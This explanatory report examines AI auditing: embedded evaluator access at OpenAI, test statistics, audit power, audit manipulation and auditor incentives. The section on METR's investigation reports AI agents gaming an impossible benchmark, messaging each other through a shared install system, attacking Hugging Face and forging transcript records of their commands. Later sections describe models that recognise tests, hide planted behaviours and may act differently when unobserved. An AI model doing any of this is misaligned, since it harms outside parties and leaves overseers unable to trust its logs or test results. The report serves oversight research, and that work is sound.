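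Apollo will cover training incentives in one report and the other three subjects in another. Each report will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency".

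Under a stricter rule for conversations with employees, Apollo can't publish what it learns unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but it is the company's own statement.

An engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot tell them about the shutdown.

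This has a reasonable purpose, since employees can misremember, and an accountant would also look for records to support what somebody said in an interview. But an accountant who found none would still decide how to use the interview in reaching an opinion, whereas here the company decides whether the public hears what the employee said.

Employees may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI has approved a list of people whom Apollo can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to reveal something embarrassing would then have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

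### Whether embedding is worth having on these terms

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff matter because they show outsiders what they have overlooked. An assessor can request a document only after learning that it might exist, and people often mention such documents in casual messages.

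OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can seek official statements about what they have learned informally. These are real concessions, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant each request.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI entered them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but doesn't think the agreements fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce likewise says its own pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

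The case for accepting limited terms is that the usual alternative is worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Testing the finished model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover all its systems or how the company responds to their alerts. Apollo would gain work if companies embedded more evaluators, but its point is sound. Even a narrow view of training adds evidence that a pre-release test could not.

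Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability is particularly difficult for embedded work, because another researcher can't easily redo an examination that relied on private data, borrowed computers and six people's conversations.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

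Apollo's main example of what late testing misses is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and while looking for ways to cheat, they discovered they could leave messages in a shared system for installing software.

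Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents then sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to forge the flags, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

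This examination differed from METR's reviews of Anthropic because an attack had already happened. The researchers could concentrate on how and why it happened instead of judging whether a catastrophe was likely. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. From server logs, they could have learned that the agents attacked Hugging Face, but much less about why.

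The transcripts were not wholly reliable, however. Some agents had learned to make it appear that they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. About 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated contained such forgeries, though all those it saw were small. An auditor who relies on a system's logs as a record of its behaviour now has to consider whether the system could have altered them.

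There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They checked some points on small samples. For example, in 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received work, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. This is good evidence that the coordinator mattered, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

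The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Their first report raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. Their second report noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a broader set of transcripts. They think this greatly strengthened their findings. An evaluator with a fixed week and one delivery of data could not have corrected the problem. Even the final set missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

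OpenAI set the scope of the review, which covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. METR had argued before the report that a thorough inquiry would need more, including, according to The Decoder, the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Without such work, Wijk and colleagues could explain what the agents were trying to do in July, but not what in their training had made them willing to do it.

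OpenAI could redact non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the authors paraphrased some of the others. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

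METR has finished its investigation and published the report on 26 August. OpenAI wrote its own account of the attack, drawing partly on METR's work. Wijk and colleagues did not see that account before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. A court or an insurer can use METR's findings to test OpenAI's version of events in early July, but METR has not vouched for what OpenAI wrote about how it responded.

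## What test results can and cannot establish

METR's investigators had to explain an attack, but most audits end with tests in which little or nothing went wrong, and the relying party has to decide how much to rely on that result. Suppose the fictional auditor Pell Ashdown sends 3,000 requests for dangerous instructions to Larkmoor's chatbot, Finch 2, which refuses them all.

### The failures a clean test allows

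Let p be the share of such requests that Finch 2 would answer, and treat each request as an independent trial. The chance that it refuses one request is 1 - p, so the chance that it refuses n in a row is (1 - p)^n. By convention, the highest plausible value of p is the one that would produce a clean test only 5 percent of the time:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3, so for a test of n requests the limit is about 3/n, unless n is very small. For Pell Ashdown's 3,000 requests, it is 0.1 percent. If Finch 2 failed at that rate and people sent it ten million such requests after the audit, it would answer about 10,000 of them.

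The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero. But a model that fails once in 5,000 requests would pass the same test more than half the time, so the hospital can't tell it from a model that never fails.

The 95 percent figure means that a model worse than the limit would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. It does not give the chance that Finch 2 itself is worse than the limit, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

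Many tests are much smaller than this one. AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, has 520, so a perfect score leaves an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the failure rate. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an auditor needs 2,995 clean answers to lower that limit to one in 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million.

Engineers use the same formula to plan tests. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) applied it to software that estimates shoppers' ages. To be 95 percent confident that the software catches at least 99.8 percent of under-age customers, they would want it to classify about 1,500 under-age faces without a mistake. They treat this as a rule of thumb, because the formula assumes every face is equally likely to cause an error, and real software finds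 some faces harder than others. The formula still works despite these differences if the tester draws cases at random from real use, because p is then the average over that use, but a list of cases written by hand doesn't meet this condition.

### Scale and repeated attempts

Evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while companies' models process billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a test can therefore miss failures even if its questions match real use perfectly.

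To get more information from each test question, researchers have used the model's output probabilities to estimate how likely it was to give a harmful answer. They fit a line to the ten highest estimates (after a suitable transformation) and extend it to predict the worst case among many more questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but the forecast is more useful than "no failures observed". It still assumes that future questions resemble those in the test.

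For AI agents, the auditor also has to consider what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and an auditor starts the agent at the beginning of each step ten times without seeing it succeed. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how many attempts this record allows in real use if the auditor wants 97.5 percent confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1 percent. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after each step. A report of no successes in 40 runs therefore means little unless the auditor also states which case applies.

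### When real use differs from the test

The upper limit holds only for requests like those in the test. If the test contains too few difficult requests, the auditor can sometimes correct for this. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes sorting test cases into classes and re-weighting the results to match how often each class is expected to occur in use.

Suppose another test had 2,900 plain requests and 100 disguised ones. Finch 2 answered two of the disguised requests and none of the plain ones, so its overall failure rate was 2 in 3,000, or about 0.07 percent. If 30 percent of the dangerous requests that Larkmoor receives are disguised, the expected failure rate is 30 percent of 2 percent, or 0.6 percent, which is nine times as high. This estimate is also much less certain, because it rests on two failures in 100 trials. Weighting cannot correct for kinds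 of requests that the auditor left out of the test.

A measured failure rate, such as 0.1 percent, is an average over many wordings. An adversary can search for a wording that succeeds nearly every time, then reuse it and share it. The average then has almost no bearing on the harm that person can do. To assess this risk, an auditor has to search for failures too and report how hard they searched.

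### What a pass is worth

The hospital ultimately wants to know how likely it is that Finch 2 has a serious flaw, given that it passed the audit. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(flaw | pass) = P(flaw) × P(pass | flaw) / [P(flaw) × P(pass | flaw) + P(sound) × P(pass | sound)]

Suppose 20 percent of chatbots like Finch 2 have a serious flaw, and 95 percent of sound ones pass the audit. Out of 1,000 such chatbots, 200 have a flaw and 800 are sound, and 760 of the sound ones pass. The number of flawed ones that also pass depends on how many flaws the audit misses.

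| | Audit misses half of flaws | Audit misses a tenth of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chatbots that pass | 100 | 20 |
| Sound chatbots that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of a flaw after a pass | About 12 percent | About 3 percent |

If the audit missed 95 percent of flaws, flawed chatbots would pass as often as sound ones, and a pass would leave the chance of a flaw at 20 percent, however long the report was. The weight of an attestation therefore depends on the audit's power, the share of real flaws it would detect. It also depends on how likely a flaw seemed before the audit. A hospital that started at 50 percent would still put the chance at about 34 percent after a pass from the weaker audit.

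Kaur uses the same reasoning to show that a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose someone thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent. After 520 clean answers, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it falls only to about 44 percent, because a model with either rate would probably have passed. Kaur applied this standard to eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

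Better test methods can provide more evidence than additional prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team exercise that would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. A single failure to break a model in this exercise is as much evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts are that its failure rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. An attack that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often can't distinguish them, so a relying party needs to know both rates, not just the red team's success rate against unsafe models.

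### How often anyone measures an audit's power

Researchers can measure an audit's power to detect faults by planting some and counting how many the auditor finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

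The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its investigations with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that examined the target's internals did worse than that tool, so deeper access didn't automatically make the audit more powerful.

If these detection rates applied to the hospital's example, a system that passed would have about a 15 percent chance of being flawed if tested with chat alone, and 10 percent if tested with the best tool. This calculation uses the example's assumption that 95 percent of sound systems pass. Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment can't be used to estimate that rate, because every model in it contained something to find.

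Power also depended on how the model had learned the fault. The best tool exposed more than 80 percent of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared with models that had learned from example conversations and had then been trained against confession by the researchers' stronger method. An auditor looking for an accidental flaw in a commercial model doesn't know which kind it resembles, so can't simply quote the average. A more capable agent, or a human team with more time, might also do better than the small model that Sheshadri and colleagues used.

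These figures come from experiments on deliberately altered models, not from audits that a hospital or insurer has relied on. ISAE 3000 does not require an auditor's report to include a detection rate. METR tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic in a similar way, by trying to defeat the companies' monitoring. A relying party could learn a lot from a similar test of the auditor.

### A hiring tool just below the pass mark

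Small samples are a problem even when an audit finds something. New York's Local Law 144 requires auditors to report impact ratios but sets no pass mark. If an employer adopts the customary 0.8, and its software selects 15 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 200 from another, the selection rates are 15 and 20 percent. The ratio is 0.75, so the software fails.

Another 300 applicants would probably produce a different ratio. The usual estimate of this variation uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is the square root of (1/15 - 1/100 + 1/40 - 1/200), or about 0.277. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 0.75 and converting back to ratios gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.44 to 1.29. The data are therefore compatible both with software that selects the first group at less than half the rate of the second and with software that favours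 the first group.

The ratio of 0.75 is an exact comparison of the two groups' selection rates among these 300 people, so the confidence interval is irrelevant to what happened to them. One group did worse, and the employer may have to explain why. The audit provides very little evidence about how the software will treat future applicants. One more selection from that group would have raised the ratio to 0.8 and turned the failure into a pass.

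A pass can be just as uninformative. If 17 people from the first group were selected, the ratio would be 0.85, with an interval of about 0.51 to 1.42. An employer could truthfully say that its software had passed a bias audit even though the data were also consistent with a ratio of little more than half.

A much larger sample would help. With the same rates and ten times as many applicants, the interval is about 0.63 to 0.89. That is good evidence that the software selects the groups at different rates, but it doesn't settle whether the true ratio is below 0.8. With a hundred times as many, the interval is about 0.71 to 0.79, so the ratio is clearly below 0.8.

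The pass mark of 0.8 applies only to the ratio between the groups' selection rates. A ratio below it doesn't show why the groups fared differently, and software can score above it without choosing the best candidates from either group.

### Whether the test supports the claim

Even a large test can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality the claim is about. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

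Larkmoor couldn't show that Finch 2 is unable to help an amateur make a nerve agent just by citing the model's poor score on a multiple-choice chemistry exam. The exam measures recall, while an amateur may mostly need help working out why an attempt failed. Similarly, if Larkmoor had trained Finch 2 on a list of dangerous requests, a perfect score on that list would be very little evidence of how the model handles other requests.

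Weak elicitation means that the tester didn't try hard or skilfully enough to bring out what the model can do. It is a particular problem in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring and a careless tester will produce one. The agent often missed the hidden behaviours in Sheshadri and colleagues' models until it had a better tool.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine trial results, tells them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. An AI auditor could likewise state in a few lines which methods it tried, how many attempts it made and what it would have done with another month.

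Selective reporting can make a sound test misleading. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has about a 5 percent chance of handling 3,000 without a failure. If Larkmoor runs 20 such tests on fresh sets of requests, it has about a 64 percent chance of at least one test with no failures, and it can publish only that one. The upper limit on the failure rate calculated from that test would be wrong, even though the test was reported accurately. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

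The usual remedy is to fix the test, including the acceptance rule, in advance and report every run. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues instead set their software's age threshold after seeing the test results, choosing a level that would produce no failures. They acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is.

### Finding a fault and showing there is none

One bad transcript can refute a claim that Finch 2 never gives out instructions for nerve agents, but no number of refusals can prove it. Companies more often make claims about rates, and for those a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur calculates that in a test of 520 prompts, this is true if the failure rate at issue is above about one in 750, while below that rate the single failure is stronger evidence. If the choice is between rates of 1 percent and half a percent, a single failure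 in 520 favours the lower rate, because the higher one would have produced about five.

A relying party should check whether the company claims its model "never" or "rarely" gives harmful answers before deciding how seriously to take one bad transcript. For nerve agents, "rarely" may not be reassuring, because one good answer could be enough to enable serious harm.

### Companies that alter a system for the audit

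So far this section has assumed that the auditee answers honestly. In December 2025 Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta had tried to make scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram less "discoverable" to Japanese regulators. Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the report, says Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Meta identified the keywords that regulators used to search its public advertisement library, repeatedly ran the same searches and removed the fraudulent advertisements it found. This barely reduced the total number of scams. A former Meta fraud investigator called it "regulatory theatre". A Meta spokesperson rejected that description and said the removals were part of genuine enforcement.

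A company can sometimes change an audit's result by altering only a few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor who compares how often a model gives each of two groups a favourable answer. Changing one answer moves the gap between the groups by at most one divided by the size of the smaller group. If the auditor asks 400 questions, split equally, a company that is one percentage point over the permitted gap has to change only two answers to meet the limit.

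The auditor can include questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them through the ordinary product. Suppose it uses five such questions, each with an 80 percent chance of escaping the company's notice. By Godinot and colleagues' formula, the auditor would have about a 2 percent chance of catching a company that changed two answers.

Some limits also remain whatever questions the auditor asks. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that an auditor who can use only one interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The company can connect the auditor to a fair model and its customers to another. The audit is then evidence only about the interface the auditor used, although the relying party thinks it is about the service customers receive.

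*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that switches models after the audit but must still give the same answers to the audit questions. A large enough model can memorise 400 answers and behave differently on all other questions. The paper proves that when models can fit any data, no method of choosing questions is better than choosing them at random.

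One defence is for the auditor to know something the company doesn't. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor has an independent idea of what plausible answers look like. For example, an auditor of a lending model might have records of who repaid past loans. If the company approves obviously bad risks to even out approval rates between the two groups, its answers will be less accurate than those of any model a lender would use. If the company knows exactly what the auditor knows, however, it can choose false answers that fit.

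Godinot and colleagues instead hide the auditor's choice of questions from the company. The company and the auditor agree on, say, 2,000 possible cases, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then reads 400 of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the company from learning which ones the auditor read. To be 95 percent sure of passing whichever 400 the auditor picks, a company one point over the limit could change about 220 answers. Five check questions would then expose the company about 37 percent of the time.

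That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, not the minimum. A company willing to take more risk could change fewer. The method also struggles when one group is small. In one dataset, the smaller group made up 8 percent of the cases, and even 50 check questions were unlikely to expose the company.

The other obvious defence is to collect answers from a second source, even an imperfect one, such as ordinary customers' accounts. None of these methods proves that customers use the same model the auditor tested, which is a separate technical problem.

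### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, even if its developer is honest. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models a mix of 746 conversations and agent sessions, some from evaluations and some from real users, and asking which were which.

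Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest, and all three companies have released newer models since.

Li and colleagues found that the scores depended partly on which company's model had written the real conversations, and they had to correct for this. They measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. It is harder to establish how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, and what they then do.

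A model's unprompted remarks about being tested are a poor guide to how often it can identify a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. An auditor who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

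Auditors with access to a model's internals can also look there for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity. This shows that the activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models act on it.

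Some evidence suggests that models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently when it changed the user's apparent identity but kept the task the same (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

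Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and behave differently once in use. Suppose an audit would normally catch 90 percent of flawed models, but half of the flawed models recognise the audit and behave perfectly. The audit then catches only 45 percent, and in the hospital's example the chance of a flaw after a pass rises from about 3 percent to about 13 percent. A model might also behave worse than usual in a test because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences, and the auditor would then fail a model that is safe in use.

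Adding more questions doesn't solve this, because the upper limit of 3/n assumes independent trials. If a model classifies its situation as a test once and behaves well from then on, 3,000 refusals may reflect that single classification. Kaur makes the same point in terms of information, arguing that when every answer follows from one choice of strategy, the answers together can't reveal more about the model than that choice does.

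Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Records of real use would provide such samples. Steinhardt objects that randomly sampled interactions don't let anyone anticipate new problems, and anticipating them is the main reason to test a model before release.

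Auditors probably need both. They can also measure how recognisable their own tests are, since Li and colleagues' software works with any evaluation built on Inspect, a widely used testing framework. If Finch 2 can recognise Pell Ashdown's 3,000 requests as tests almost every time, the hospital should know that before it relies on the refusals.

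## Who pays, chooses and checks the auditor

Larkmoor pays for Pell Ashdown's report and decides whether to hire the auditor again next year. The report would look much weaker if Pell Ashdown admitted that Finch 2 recognised the tests.

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier audit contract to forbid paying more for a good result. They add that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still expect future work, or continued access, to depend on its findings. Suppose Pell Ashdown makes a profit of $200,000 a year from Larkmoor and would keep the client for another five years by writing a friendly report. A critical report then costs it $1 million. If softened reports come to light 5 percent of the time, the penalty for writing one must exceed $20 million for honesty to be more profitable. If someone re-checks a fifth of all audits and always spots the softening, a penalty of just over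 $5 million is enough. Many auditors would be honest anyway, but the hospital can't tell which ones.

Larkmoor can also get a lenient report from an honest auditor. Suppose five audit firms sincerely disagree about how serious a failure has to be to justify a qualified opinion, and four of them would qualify their opinion on Finch 2. Larkmoor only has to hire the fifth to get a clean opinion, and the hospital never learns what the other four would have written.

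An auditor can please a client without writing anything false by agreeing to leave out an awkward subject. Desai describes a developer that disputes a finding about a security flaw and pushes to narrow the scope. Consulting adds to the pressure. If Pell Ashdown hopes to sell Larkmoor advice worth several times the audit fee, an unfavorable report could lose it that work as well as the audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

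The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories in heavily polluting industries to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

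The plants chose and paid their auditors. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, then a little under $500, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board, covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

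- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

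The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings across all pollutants as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, and only 7 percent above it. In the re-checks, 19 percent were in that band and 59 percent were above the limit.

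The new system cut that false reporting by about 80 percent, but auditors still placed 39 percent of the treated plants in the suspicious band for particles, when the re-checks found only 14 percent there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

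About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports this as a 28 percent fall. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants enlarged the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

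Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the board punished offenders. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity or water in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit, so honest reports gave those plants little reason to clean up.

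### Why nobody can say which part worked

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and re-checks as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. It had too few plants to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money or pass some back to the plant. Re-checks do less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything.

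The bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump elsewhere. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

The uncertainty matters because Gujarat adopted only some of the package. From 2015 the board's software assigned auditors at random and plants paid a fixed fee. But 3ie, which supported the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board had still not introduced on-site re-checks by 2019. Its officials reviewed the auditors' reports instead, which is a poor way to find invented measurements.

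The idea has since become national policy in India. Rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025 require random assignment of auditors and bar them from examining their own earlier work. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits that a project's owner may assign, so how far assignment is random in practice will depend on how officials reconcile the two provisions.

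### How far this carries to AI

Larkmoor has the same power over Pell Ashdown as a Gujarati plant has over its auditor. The experiment also gives reason to doubt some popular remedies. Gujarat's auditors already had to be certified, had to rotate and could lose their certificates, yet a third of the state's pollution readings were false or close to it.

The re-checks would be much harder to copy for AI audits. Two chemists who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar results, and the law sets the limit. Two honest auditors of a chatbot could reach different conclusions because they attacked it in different ways or because Larkmoor changed it between audits. If the first auditor's pay depended on matching the second's findings, an honest difference would look like a false report.

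Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. If only four firms can audit a frontier developer, Larkmoor will meet each of them again soon, so each has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor would.

Finally, the plants had a legal duty to submit audits, and the board often punished plants. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Even so, roughly three plants in ten submitted no report each year. A developer that has volunteered for an audit could refuse an auditor it disliked, or refuse the audit altogether.

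### When the buyer pays

Multinational companies often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory to account for some factories being worse than others.

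Auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). They recorded 4 percent fewer if anyone on the team had audited that factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses found, on average, one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

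These effects are far smaller than the one in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so even a factory that paid had little control. However, nobody assigned the payer at random, although the researchers allowed for many differences between audits. Without re-checks, they also couldn't tell how many violations each team had missed.

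Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

In 2001, the year it collapsed, the American energy company Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits and hidden debts in outside partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. The firm had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Andersen's staff shredded documents as investigators closed in. In *Making environmental audits honest*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues treat Enron as an example of the problem they found in Gujarat, auditors who were more loyal to their clients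 than to the public.

Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte reviewed the quality controls at Andersen, Enron's auditor, and passed them around the time Enron failed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The Act also restricted the consulting that auditors can do for audit clients. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

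The PCAOB's inspections give some idea of how often audits fall short in a mature field. Its inspectors reported serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46 percent in 2023. At the four largest American firms, the figure was 20 percent, down from 26 percent. In these deficient audits, the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been right. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

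Financial auditors have detailed criteria, professional exams and a regulator that can fine them, and inspectors still find opinions issued without enough evidence. AI auditors have far fewer of these safeguards, and no one inspects enough of their work to measure how often they make the same mistake.

Review by competitors has been proposed again, this time for AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Some people thought this unlikely because the two sides compete fiercely. The accounting firms, by contrast, had a reason to be lenient, since a firm that wrote a harsh review could expect one in return.

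### Changing who pays and who chooses

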